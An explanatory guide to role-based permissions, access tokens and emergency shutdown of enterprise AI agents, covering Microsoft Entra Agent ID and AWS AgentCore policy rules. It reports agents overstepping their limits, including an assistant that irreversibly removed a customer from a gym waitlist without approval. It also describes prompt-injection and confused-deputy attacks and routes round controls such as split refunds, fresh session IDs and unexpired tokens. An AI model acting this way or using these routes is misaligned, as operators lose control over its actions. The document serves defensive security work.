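# Role-based permissions and shutdown controls for AI agents in companies

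## What controls a company has over an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A company might connect one to its mailbox, customer records and accounting system, give it a goal in ordinary language ("process this week's invoices") and let the model choose the steps. The agent works in a loop. The model issues a tool call, which is a request to run a function, command or outside service. The program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call.

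Companies control AI agents partly through permissions, which set in advance what an agent may do, and partly through emergency shutdowns, which stop an agent that is already running. Both controls developed from older ways of managing employee accounts and ordinary business software. Most of the difficulty in applying them to agents arises because agents are not very similar to employees or ordinary software.

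### An invoice and an unexpected renewal

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies' security managers, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process invoices. All three handle routine invoices about equally well. They differ when a subscription to a document-signing service that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognizes that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone with the authority to decide. The conventional program stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay.

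An agent can renew a vendor's contract without violating any individual permission. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, but nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and put an approval step outside the agent, so that routine invoices go through but a new commitment needs a person's approval.

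On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that took a shortcut of this kind. The assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and it could not reverse the removal.

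Giving an AI agent an employee's account is risky because the account often allows more access than any one task needs. The company relies on an employee's judgment not to use the extra access, but an agent lacks that judgment and works at software speed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

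Fixed rules are also harder to write for an agent than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent has no fixed program to write such a list for, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper's example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The tightest suitable policy lets the agent do only two things in GitLab, which are to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. Writing a new policy from scratch is safe but discards what the agent has learned so far, while basing it on the agent's accumulated notes risks letting hostile text in those notes shape the permissions. The paper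 treats this as an open research problem, and companies use coarser limits in the meantime.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose the invoice agent tries to renew the subscription. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, sends the model its instructions, the correspondence so far and a list of tools. The model usually runs on another company's servers. It returns a request to run the payment function with a certain vendor and amount, but no money has moved yet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an October study of how law deals with halting machines, builds on this gap between request and execution. A model's output becomes an action only when a program executes it, and that program is conventional software that conventional measures can stop, whatever the model produces.

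The harness can run the request, drop it, check it against a rule or hold it until a person approves. If the harness runs it, the call may then pass through a gateway, a server that the company places between its agents and their tools. The gateway can inspect the function, the vendor, the amount and the agent's identity, and can refuse the call. The payment system then receives the call, along with proof of which account is making it, and sends the money if that account is allowed to make payments.

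The device, meaning the laptop or server that runs the harness, is the layer beneath all these controls. Its operating system can block the harness from certain files, programs and network addresses. For a local agent, which runs on an employee's own computer, this layer can matter more than the gateway because a command that deletes a folder on that computer never crosses the network.

An enforcement point is any place where software holds an action until it has checked a rule. The table lists the places where a company can intervene before an agent's actions take effect. It draws on Perez's list of places where a halt can be applied and on OpenAI's advice about where controls belong. Perez also lists the electricity supply and the processors that run the model, but few companies that use agents control either.

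| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt or refusal does there | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program (harness) | The company, or the vendor hosting the agent | Refuses a call, waits for approval, or ends the process | Calls already on their way; a fresh copy started elsewhere |
| Gateway | The company | Refuses a call or cuts off a tool | The agent may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
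| Account | The company, with the owner of the target system | Removes permissions or disables the account | Passes already issued; work that other systems have accepted |
| Model service | The model provider | Ends the supply of new output | The harness, with its earlier calls still running |
| Device | The company's IT department | Blocks files, programs or network connections | Jobs that the agent started on other machines |

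Halting an agent at any point does not undo messages it has already sent or payments it has already made. This is a reason to check an action before it takes effect and, as OpenAI advises, as close to the effect as possible. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The code repository contains hidden instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. If the repository itself blocks unsafe changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not merge it, the attack only wastes some time.

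An instruction to the model, such as "never sign contracts", does not belong in the table. It may well reduce the number of bad requests, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it cannot serve as an enforcement point. If a check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can keep trying until one of the remaining 1% gets through.

Controls at all of these places have release labels, such as "general availability" for a feature that the vendor calls finished and supports in production, or "preview" for one still being tested. Vendors can therefore promise very different things for products with nearly identical descriptions.

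### Roles, rules and passes

Most companies already write down permissions by role. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as accounts-payable clerk, and then assigns people or agents to it. When the clerks' duties change, the administrator edits the role instead of each account. A role's permissions typically reflect what a defined function in the organization needs, according to the glossary entry *role based access control* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized the model in 1992. It became the predominant model because it makes the security of large networks cheaper to administer, according to NIST's project page *Role Based Access Control RBAC*.

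A role can determine whether the invoice agent may use the payment function, but it cannot be used to separate invoices from contract renewals if both go through that function. Attribute-based access control takes more of the situation into account. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2019), written for US federal agencies, defines it as basing the decision on attributes of the requester, the resource and the operation, and sometimes on surrounding conditions such as the time of day.

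A policy rule is a written condition that software checks before it allows or refuses an action. For example, a rule for the invoice agent might allow a payment if the agent's current task is invoice processing, an approved purchase order matches the invoice, and the amount is under 5,000 euros. The renewal has no purchase order, so the rule does not allow it. If the person writing the rule had not thought to require a purchase order and had included only the vendor and amount, the rule would have allowed the renewal.

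Under default deny, a system refuses every action that no rule expressly allows. The six agencies apply the idea to agents themselves, saying that a company should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it. Failing closed applies when the check itself breaks down. If the policy server is down and the gateway cannot get an answer, a gateway that fails closed refuses the call, and one that fails open lets it pass. A company can have default deny in its rules and still fail open when the server crashes. NIST defines a similar term, *fail secure*, as a way of ending system functions that "prevents loss of secure state". The drawback of failing closed is that one broken policy server can hold up every agent that depends on it.

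The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when the system starts instead of at each call. In their example, an attacker compromises one component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on its early approvals, so the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check every time.

An access token, a temporary digital pass that lets a program use a service, may keep working after an administrator disables an agent's account. If the agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00 and the administrator disables its account at 9:05, a service that checks only the token may accept it until 10:00. OpenAI recommends starting each job with a token for that task, tied to the agent and to whoever requested the work, and exchanging it for narrower, short-lived tokens that each allow a particular action on a particular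 resource.

### Acting for a person, or in its own name

An agent can act on a user's behalf or under its own account. When it acts for an employee, it works within that employee's permissions, ideally a small part of them. For example, an assistant that searches company files for an employee should find only files that the employee could open. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, calls the permissions handed over a grant. It defines an approval as a person's explicit confirmation, which permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. Granting too much access is dangerous because an agent with all of a finance director's permissions can do whatever the finance director can.

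An agent that runs under its own account has an agent identity, an entry in the company's directory that belongs to the agent rather than to a person. This suits work that starts automatically, such as a nightly check of unpaid bills. But the agent's permissions no longer follow those of the person giving instructions. This can lead to the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets the agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. The six agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, and the evidence in the logs is lost.

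The two arrangements can be combined, and probably should be. OpenAI wants every request for access to show who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, in a form that another system can verify. The agencies want each agent to have its own keys. Separate identities also help in an emergency, because an administrator can disable an agent's own account without locking out the employee whose login it would otherwise use.

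It is not yet settled how different vendors' systems should pass this information to one another. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for NIST, came out in February. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on NIST's next steps.

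### Halting an agent that is already running

An emergency halt can end the agent's process, withdraw its access, or let it keep working with narrower permissions. People use the word "stop" for all of these, as does some legislation. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state. It is hard to say what a safe state would be for an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment.

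Ending the process shuts down the agent's program. It is the quickest measure and the easiest to misread, because a command can keep running after it is reported as stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user interrupted a harness during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had aborted, but in all three trials the command kept running for about half a minute and finished its work.

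*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and time-limit functions of six widely used frameworks for building AI agents and found that none reliably held actions back. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding. It is less clear how often this does damage. When Khan used live models to drive the frameworks, an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on more realistic tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. A separate gate outside the framework fixed the problem, provided every action had to pass through it.

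A company can withdraw an agent's access by disabling its account or cancelling its tokens. This can block work that has moved beyond the original process. OpenAI tells companies to treat stopping a task and revoking access as separate operations and to be ready to do both, because ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a token does not stop work already underway.

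Cancelling an agent's task and revoking its access can still leave work running in other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has placed a job in another system's queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a remote program can still pick up the queued job and complete the reservation. In the paper's simulated tests, a late action of this kind got through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority at the source. It failed once the receiving system itself blocked anything relying on the old authority. For a company, that means finding out where an agent has left work before declaring it stopped.

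Narrowing permissions leaves the agent running with less power. An invoice agent might lose the payment function but continue reading invoices and preparing them for a person to pay. The six agencies recommend automatic triggers that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI favours revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, so that the agent can continue useful work. How far such gradual restriction can replace a full stop is disputed. It works only if enforcement points check the agent's current permissions at each call, because otherwise the agent could keep using its old permissions through a pass that is still valid.

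## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: giving agents their own accounts and roles

Microsoft Entra ID is the directory where many companies keep their employees' accounts. When an employee opens a mailbox or a shared file, Entra checks the account and issues an access token for that service. Each company has its own section of the directory, which Microsoft calls a tenant. Entra Agent ID lets companies give AI agents their own accounts in the directory, with permissions that administrators can see and withdraw.

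Microsoft says the core product is generally available, though several related features are still in preview. Microsoft edits the documentation often, so this section follows the version from autumn 2026 and also draws on *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a running log of the changes.

Some companies have these accounts without planning for them. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, gives every new agent an agent identity, and companies cannot opt out, according to KBY Technologies' 30 November news report, *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*.

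### Blueprints, agent identities and agent users

A company creates agent accounts from a blueprint, a template that holds the basic settings and credentials for a group of agents. Each account, called an agent identity, belongs to one agent. Some agents also need a mailbox or a place in a Teams channel, which only user accounts can have, so an agent identity can be linked to one user account, called an agent user.

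| Object | Purpose | Permissions | People responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Template and credentials for a group of agents | Can pass permissions on to its agents | Sponsor required, owners optional |
| Agent identity | One agent's own account | Directory roles; permissions to act for itself or for a person | Sponsor required, owners optional |
| Agent user | A user account for mail, chat and similar services | Roles, groups and licences, much like an employee's | Sponsor, owners and manager all optional |

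Only the blueprint has credentials; agent identities and agent users have no passwords or certificates of their own. This makes the blueprint a valuable target. Anyone who can add a credential to it can act as every agent made from it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a technical analysis from June. An ordinary business application has one account per tenant, while a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, each with different permissions. A software vendor can also publish a blueprint from which its customers create agents in their own tenants. The vendor's credential works for all these agents, so the customers depend on the vendor to protect it.

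An administrator can give permissions to each agent identity separately or let agents inherit them from the blueprint. Inheritance covers delegated permissions, which an agent uses when it acts for a signed-in person. The administrator can list the exact permissions to pass on, or pass on everything the blueprint has for a given application. With the broader setting, any permission the blueprint later receives for that application also reaches all of its agents. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list. Datadog Security Labs points out that inherited permissions are easy to overlook because Entra adds them when it issues a token and does not show them on the agent identity.

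Agents can also hold directory roles, but Entra blocks the most powerful ones, such as Global Administrator, which can change almost anything in the tenant. Datadog Security Labs found that an agent could still become an Exchange Administrator, with control over the company's email system, or a Global Reader, who can view settings throughout the tenant.

A company can limit how long an agent keeps its access by setting an end date on the agent's access package, which bundles group memberships, application permissions and roles. As that date approaches, the agent's sponsor receives a notice and can let the access expire or request an extension, which needs a new approval. On 17 November Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends temporary role activation to agents, so an agent doesn't have to keep a powerful role between the tasks that require it.

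### Who is responsible for an agent

Every blueprint and agent identity must have a sponsor when it is created. The sponsor is usually a team lead or business manager who knows what the agent is for and decides whether the company still needs it. Owners do the technical work, such as changing settings and credentials. An agent user can also have a manager, who can request access for it but, according to Microsoft, cannot modify or delete it.

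A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can enable it again. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a correction to Microsoft's pages, which had been inconsistent on this point. The arrangement suits emergencies because the sponsor, who is most likely to notice odd behaviour, can act without waiting for the IT department, and someone else must then decide whether to restart the agent.

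An orphaned agent is one that keeps its access after the people responsible for it have left or lost track of it. When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. The agent still has a sponsor, but the manager may know nothing about it. Making a group the sponsor probably works better, because every member then has a sponsor's powers and some are likely to remember why the agent exists.

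Sponsorship may mean less as agents become easier to create. From November 2026, ordinary employees can create blueprints unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). An employee who creates one without naming a sponsor generally becomes the sponsor. This satisfies the rule that every agent needs a sponsor, even though nobody has decided whether that employee is the right person.

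### How an agent gets an access token

Conditional Access is Microsoft's system of policy rules for deciding who may get a token. An administrator writes each rule as an if-then statement, for example "if the agent handles confidential data, block access". The rules apply at one particular moment in a series of exchanges. For an agent that works in its own name, such as one that compiles a report every night, the exchanges run as follows:

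1. The agent's software sends the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an intermediate token, which is good only for another exchange.
3. The software presents the intermediate token and asks for access to one service, such as the company's file store.
4. Entra checks the Conditional Access policies. If one of them blocks the agent, the process ends here. Otherwise Entra issues an access token for that service.
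5. The agent presents the access token to the service, which decides what the agent may do there.

Conditional Access does not apply to the intermediate token. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* justifies this by saying that the token gives no access to Microsoft Graph, the main programming interface to a company's Microsoft data, and that the agent must still pass the check in step 4 before doing any work.

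When an agent acts for an employee, the employee signs in first. As Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes, the agent's software then sends Entra the employee's token and proof that the software comes from the blueprint, and receives a new token for the service it needs. The new token is in the employee's name, so Conditional Access evaluates the employee and not the agent. A policy that blocks all agent identities therefore doesn't affect agents that act for people, and an administrator who turns it on could easily believe that every agent had stopped.

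An agent user needs one more exchange, from the agent identity to the user account. A Conditional Access rule for "all users" covers employees but not agent users, so an administrator has to select agents acting as users instead. That selection applies to all agent users, because Conditional Access cannot yet select particular ones by group.

For an employee, Conditional Access can require extra proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An agent working under its own account cannot provide this, so the only option is to block it. Administrators can choose which agents to block by blueprint, risk level, or labels such as the sensitivity of the data they handle. Newer policies can also take into account the state of the device an agent runs on.

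Conditional Access protects only services that rely on Entra for sign-in. If an agent reaches a service with an API key (a long-lived password for programs), it does not request a token from Entra, so the policy does not apply. Conditional Access also checks token requests, not individual tool calls, so it cannot distinguish an invoice payment from a contract renewal made with the same token.

Agent ID is available to every Entra customer, but Conditional Access for agents costs extra. According to the autumn documentation, it required either Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 with at least Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3.

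### Fifty agents, one of them misbehaving

Suppose a company approves a blueprint for invoice agents and creates fifty agents from it, one for each regional office. If the agent in Lyon starts opening personnel files, an administrator can disable that agent or the blueprint.

An administrator can disable the Lyon agent with one click in Entra's administration pages, and the agent's owner or sponsor can do it through their own account portal. Entra then stops issuing the agent new tokens, while the other 49 agents keep processing invoices. This is the right choice if the fault is limited to that agent, for example if someone gave it access to the wrong folder or it read a document containing hostile instructions.

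Disabling the Lyon agent's account is not enough if an attacker has the blueprint's credential, because the attacker could still ask for tokens as the agent in Madrid or Milan. It also would not fix a bad permission that all fifty agents inherit. Disabling the blueprint blocks the existing agents and prevents anyone from creating more, but it also halts invoice processing at every office. If the company uses the blueprint in several tenants, perhaps because subsidiaries have their own, the button is labelled "Disable in all tenants" and agents there may fail as well.

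An administrator who does not yet know the cause might disable the Lyon agent immediately, then check the blueprint's credentials and sign-in records. Any sign of a new or stolen credential would justify disabling the blueprint. For a response broader than disabling one agent but narrower than disabling the blueprint, an administrator can select several agents in the administration pages and disable them together, or use a Conditional Access policy to block every agent from one blueprint in a single tenant.

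If the Lyon agent also has an agent user, disabling only the user account is a mistake, because the agent identity can still get tokens and use its own permissions after the mailbox and Teams account stop working. Rencore, whose software checks Microsoft tenants for such problems, calls this a "half-decommissioned" agent.

Deleting the blueprint is a poor emergency measure because, according to Microsoft, Entra deletes the fifty agent identities in a background job that may run hours or days later. The company then has 30 days to reverse the deletion. The agents are unaffected if it restores the blueprint's account in its tenant before the job runs, but after that someone has to restore all fifty individually.

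If an agent has been compromised, Microsoft tells companies to replace its credentials before enabling it again. The credentials belong to the blueprint, so replacing them for Lyon replaces them for every office.

### How long a disabled agent can keep working

In Entra, too, an account can keep its access for a time after it is disabled. When an administrator deactivates an application, Entra issues it no new tokens, but "existing tokens remain valid until they expire", according to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*. That page covers applications in general, which include blueprints. Microsoft similarly describes disabling a single agent as a way to keep it from receiving tokens.

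The remaining time is usually under an hour, according to *Deactivating an Entra ID Application*, an article about ordinary applications. Microsoft gives no number on its own page, but says the time depends on the default token lifetime and any lifetime policy the company has set. A company that has extended its token lifetime will wait longer.

Each token works for only one service, so a disabled agent loses access to each service when that service's token expires. Suppose the Lyon agent got a token for email at 13:20 and one for the file store at 13:55, each valid for an hour, and the administrator disabled the agent at 14:10. The agent could keep reading email for ten minutes and personnel files for 45.

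Microsoft's continuous access evaluation can force a new check before a token expires. Microsoft mentions this mechanism in its guidance on agents but doesn't specify whether disabling an agent triggers it. A company could test this on a harmless agent. Until then, it should assume that tokens issued before an agent was disabled will work until they expire.

To stop the Lyon agent immediately, an administrator must therefore also act outside Entra, for example by ending the agent's process or blocking its account in the file store. Blocking the account is more dependable, because ending the process doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the token to another computer.

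Owners can re-enable a disabled agent, and may do so in good faith if they see, for example, that an invoice agent has stopped working. To prevent this with ordinary applications, Microsoft advises removing an application's other owners before deactivating it. The same precaution makes sense for a blueprint under investigation.

### Blocking every agent, and Microsoft's warnings about it

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends three Conditional Access policies for companies that want to stop all their agents during a serious incident. One blocks agent identities, another blocks agent users, and a third blocks employees from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on their behalf. Microsoft wants companies to try all three in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have blocked without blocking it. That takes time, so a company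 that wants this option should set up and test the policies before an incident.

Microsoft warns that agents already in use may begin to fail if agent identities are unavailable. Some of its own products rely on these identities, including agents in Copilot Studio and Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams. Without them, these products may break or fall back on ordinary application accounts. Help-desk staff may then get complaints about features that failed without a clear error message. KBY Technologies also tells administrators to keep one particular blueprint application enabled because Copilot Studio depends on it.

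Microsoft also warns that teams that can't use agent identities may build their agents with generic application accounts, which makes the agents harder to tell apart from other software. The company would then have as many agents as before but know less about them. Microsoft has a commercial interest in companies using Agent ID, but the concern is reasonable because teams with deadlines often use whatever type of account still works.

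Preventing the creation of agent identities is more disruptive than blocking their tokens. Employees can bring in an outside vendor's agent by consenting to its blueprint. Entra has no setting that blocks consent for agents alone, so an administrator has to turn off employees' consent for all applications. To stop Security Copilot from creating any agent identities, the company must delete its Security Copilot computing capacity, which shuts down the whole product. People in any of eight administrative roles can then switch the product back on.

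### Detecting a risky agent

Entra ID Protection, which is in preview for agents, helps administrators notice a misbehaving agent so that they can disable it. It establishes what is normal for each agent and flags departures from it. It flags agents that try to reach unfamiliar resources, sign in much more often than usual, repeatedly fail to access resources they have no permission to use, or act for a person whose own account looks compromised. It also compares activity with attack patterns that Microsoft knows about. Microsoft lists one more detection, which only records that an administrator has confirmed a compromise.

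Microsoft classes all of these detections as "offline", meaning that Entra analyses the activity after the sign-in. If the company has a Conditional Access policy that blocks high-risk agents, Entra can refuse an agent's next request for a token once its risk level rises to high. But the agent may have been active for some time by then, and it can still use any tokens it holds. The block is useful against an attack that lasts for days, but it is unlikely to prevent a wrong payment that takes a few seconds.

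The detections also concern where an agent signs in and what it tries to access. ID Protection would detect nothing unusual if an invoice agent renewed a contract through its usual payment system at its usual hour.

When an administrator responds to an alert by selecting "Confirm compromise", the agent's risk level is set to high, which blocks the agent only if the company already has a policy that acts on high risk. Selecting "Disable" works without such a policy.

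Investigators may have trouble identifying agents in the logs. Entra's audit log lists the creation of an agent identity as "add service principal", the same entry it uses for ordinary application accounts, so investigators have to check a separate field to see that an agent was involved. The Microsoft Graph activity logs list agent identities as applications and agent users as users, so investigators have to match them against the sign-in records to tell which are agents.

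### Inactive agents and agents without an identity

Agents often outlast the projects they were created for. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 29 October 2026) describes a free Entra policy for such agents. After 60 days without activity, Entra notifies the agent's owners and sponsors. It disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it a year later, after 455 days. Companies cannot change these periods.

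An administrator has to turn the policy on. It can disable agents that the company still needs. An agent that helps with the annual accounts every January would lose its access in the spring, and its users might not find out until the following year. The administrator can exclude such agents. If an agent has no owner or sponsor, Entra can send the notices to a fallback address, such as a shared mailbox. The policy is still in preview, without a service guarantee, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features of this kind for production work. Bradley recommends turning it on anyway, after checking for seasonal agents and missing owners. That seems right, since an administrator or owner can re-enable an agent that the policy has disabled by mistake.

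The inactivity policy can miss agents that nobody needs. For example, an orphaned agent that runs a report every night never becomes inactive, even if the report's readers left long ago. Microsoft's custom lifecycle policies, also in preview, address this by requiring someone to confirm periodically that an agent should still exist. Unlike the inactivity policy, they require a paid licence.

Some agents have no agent identity, so these policies don't cover them. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, created agents as ordinary application accounts. Some of these agents carry a tag that marks them as AI agents, but Entra treats them like any other application. Microsoft began letting companies migrate their older Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID on 24 August and started migrating some automatically in September, according to *Microsoft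 Entra Agent ID*. Microsoft publishes separate migration instructions for agents that companies built themselves on ordinary application accounts.

A policy that blocks "all agent identities" doesn't cover older agents that a company hasn't yet moved to Agent ID. The company has to find those agents' accounts among its other applications and disable them separately.

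## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: policy rules checked at a gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for building and running agents. Its Policy feature lets a company write rules that the AgentCore gateway applies to each tool call. These rules can distinguish a small refund from a large one, which Entra cannot do if an agent makes both with the same token.

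Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). By late 2026, the documentation also covered rules based on what an agent has already done in the same session.

### How the gateway handles a refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds. An employee signs in and asks it to refund $450 on order 12345. The model produces a tool call with the refund tool's name, the order number and the amount. The agent's program sends the call and the employee's access token to the gateway.

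According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway then takes the employee's identity and role from the token, and the tool, order and amount from the call. It passes them to a policy engine, which holds the company's rules and checks the request against them. If the engine allows the call, the gateway runs the refund tool. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and the refund doesn't go through.

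The agent's own program plays no part in the decision. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why. A model can invent a harmful action or follow hostile instructions hidden in something it reads (an attack called prompt injection), so a company should treat it as untrusted. Developers could write checks into every agent or tool, but security staff would then have to audit code in many places. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, by contrast, puts its rules inside the agent's program.

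The employee's role comes from the token, which the model cannot alter, but the amount comes from the model, which may have misread the order or followed a hostile message. A rule can cap the amount but can't correct it if it is wrong.

Agents reach the gateway through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would never allow it to use, which makes the model less likely to attempt a forbidden call. A call to a listed tool can still be refused, because the gateway receives the amount only when the agent makes the call.

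MCP also covers "resources", such as documents for the model to read, and "prompts", which are ready-made instructions. The gateway lets both through regardless of the policy rules, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. If the shop wants its rules to protect customer records, it would therefore have to offer them through a tool rather than as MCP resources.

### Writing and testing the refund rule

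The shop wants only refund clerks to give refunds, and only for less than $1,000. It can write this rule in Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS developed. The gateway's address is shortened below.

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
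  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-clerk" &&
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

"Permit" is the rule's effect. The principal is whoever makes the request, here a user who signed in through the company's login service. The action is the refund tool. The resource is the gateway that receives the call. In AgentCore, the resource is always a gateway, never an individual order or bank account. The lines after "when" are conditions, and "&&" means all of them must hold. The user must have a role, that role must be refund clerk, and the amount must be below 1,000.

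| Request | Comparison with the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A refund clerk asks for $500 | Role and amount both match | Allowed |
| A refund clerk asks for $2,000 | Role matches, amount is too high | Refused |
| A marketing employee asks for $500 | Amount matches, role does not | Refused |

AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* runs the $500 and $2,000 tests with the same limit and gets the same decisions. The tutorial's gateway has no login, so its rule has no role condition. The role condition above follows an example in AWS's *Common policy patterns*.

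The engine denies the marketing employee's refund because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it. This is called default deny, and it means an engine with no rules denies every request.

The role test works only if the gateway receives the employee's token. If the agent signs in under its own account and that account has the refund-clerk role, the marketing employee could use the agent to issue refunds that their own role doesn't allow. This is known as the confused deputy problem. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists not passing on the user's identity as a common mistake.

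The rule also doesn't check whether the shop owes the customer a refund. An ordinary Cedar rule can test what the agent puts in the call, but it can't retrieve the order. A $500 refund on a $40 order would pass, so the refund system still has to compare the amount with what the customer paid.

### Prohibitions and emergency halts

A Cedar rule can also begin with "forbid", and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Suppose the shop adds a rule that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A clerk's $500 refund on a 100-day-old order satisfies the permission, but it also matches the prohibition, so the engine refuses it. The sequence of the rules makes no difference. If the order date is an input to the refund tool, however, the model supplies it, and a wrong date could cause the engine to allow a refund that the rule should forbid.

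An administrator can use prohibitions to stop tool calls in an emergency. *Common policy patterns* gives a one-line rule that forbids every tool call, and narrower versions that disable one tool or block one user. Rule changes take effect within a few seconds, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. Under the full ban, the agent's program keeps running but can't use tools through the gateway.

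A company should rehearse the halt, because AWS's instructions are not entirely consistent. The one-line rule names no particular gateway, but the tutorial warns that the service rejects rules with unrestricted resources. By default, AWS also analyses new rules for likely errors and rejects any that raise a finding. One check is for rules that deny everything, which is what an emergency halt is meant to do. An administrator can set AWS to ignore such findings, but should know before an incident whether that is necessary.

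The same rehearsal should include a breakdown of the policy engine, to find out whether the gateway fails closed.

### Logging and enforcing

A company can connect a policy engine to its gateway in enforcing mode or log-only mode. Like Entra's report-only mode, log-only mode records decisions without acting on them. Individual rules have a similar switch, so a company can try out one new rule while the others remain in force.

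Suppose the shop is considering a lower limit. It adds a rule that forbids refunds of $500 or more and sets it to log-only. Over the next two weeks the agent makes 2,000 refunds, and the log shows that the new rule would have changed the decision on 40 of them. Staff can review those 40 cases before deciding whether to enforce the rule. If there were no such cases, they would know that the rule fits recent business, but not how it would affect returns after Christmas.

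The two switches can produce surprising results together. If the engine is in log-only mode, none of its rules, including the emergency halt, can stop a call. If the engine is enforcing but the only rule that permits refunds is in log-only mode, the gateway refuses every refund, because a log-only rule can't permit a call.

AWS recommends running the whole engine in log-only mode first and enforcing the rules once the logs show the expected decisions. That seems sensible for an agent already in use, because default deny would block any legitimate call that the rule writers forgot. For a new agent that can move money, however, the rules would not block any calls during the trial, so the company would need some other limit on refunds until enforcement begins.

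### Two refunds of $900

An ordinary Cedar rule applies to each request separately, so an agent can get around a $1,000 refund limit by splitting an $1,800 refund into two refunds of $900.

AWS addresses this with a second open-source language, Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that require an approval within the past hour, limit how often an action can happen, or keep a running total. The shop could forbid any refund that would bring the session's total to $1,000 or more. The agent's first $900 refund would pass and its second would fail.

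The running total covers one session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. A new identifier starts a new total, so if the agent's own program chooses the identifiers, a faulty or compromised program could avoid the limit by starting a new session for each refund. It would be safer for other software to assign them. Within a session, a rule can look back at most 24 hours.

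Timing is another difficulty because agents often make several calls at once. InfoQ (2026) pointed out in its August report on Dogwood that a rule that works when calls happen one after another can fail when they overlap. AWS records a call's response only when the action finishes. If a rule adds up completed refunds and the agent sends two together, the engine could check each before the other appears in the record. AWS tells developers to wait for one action to finish before starting another that depends on it, which leaves part of the safeguard to the agent's program.

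### Calls that do not pass through the gateway

The gateway's rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway. If the agent can run the refund tool another way, the $1,000 limit doesn't apply to those calls.

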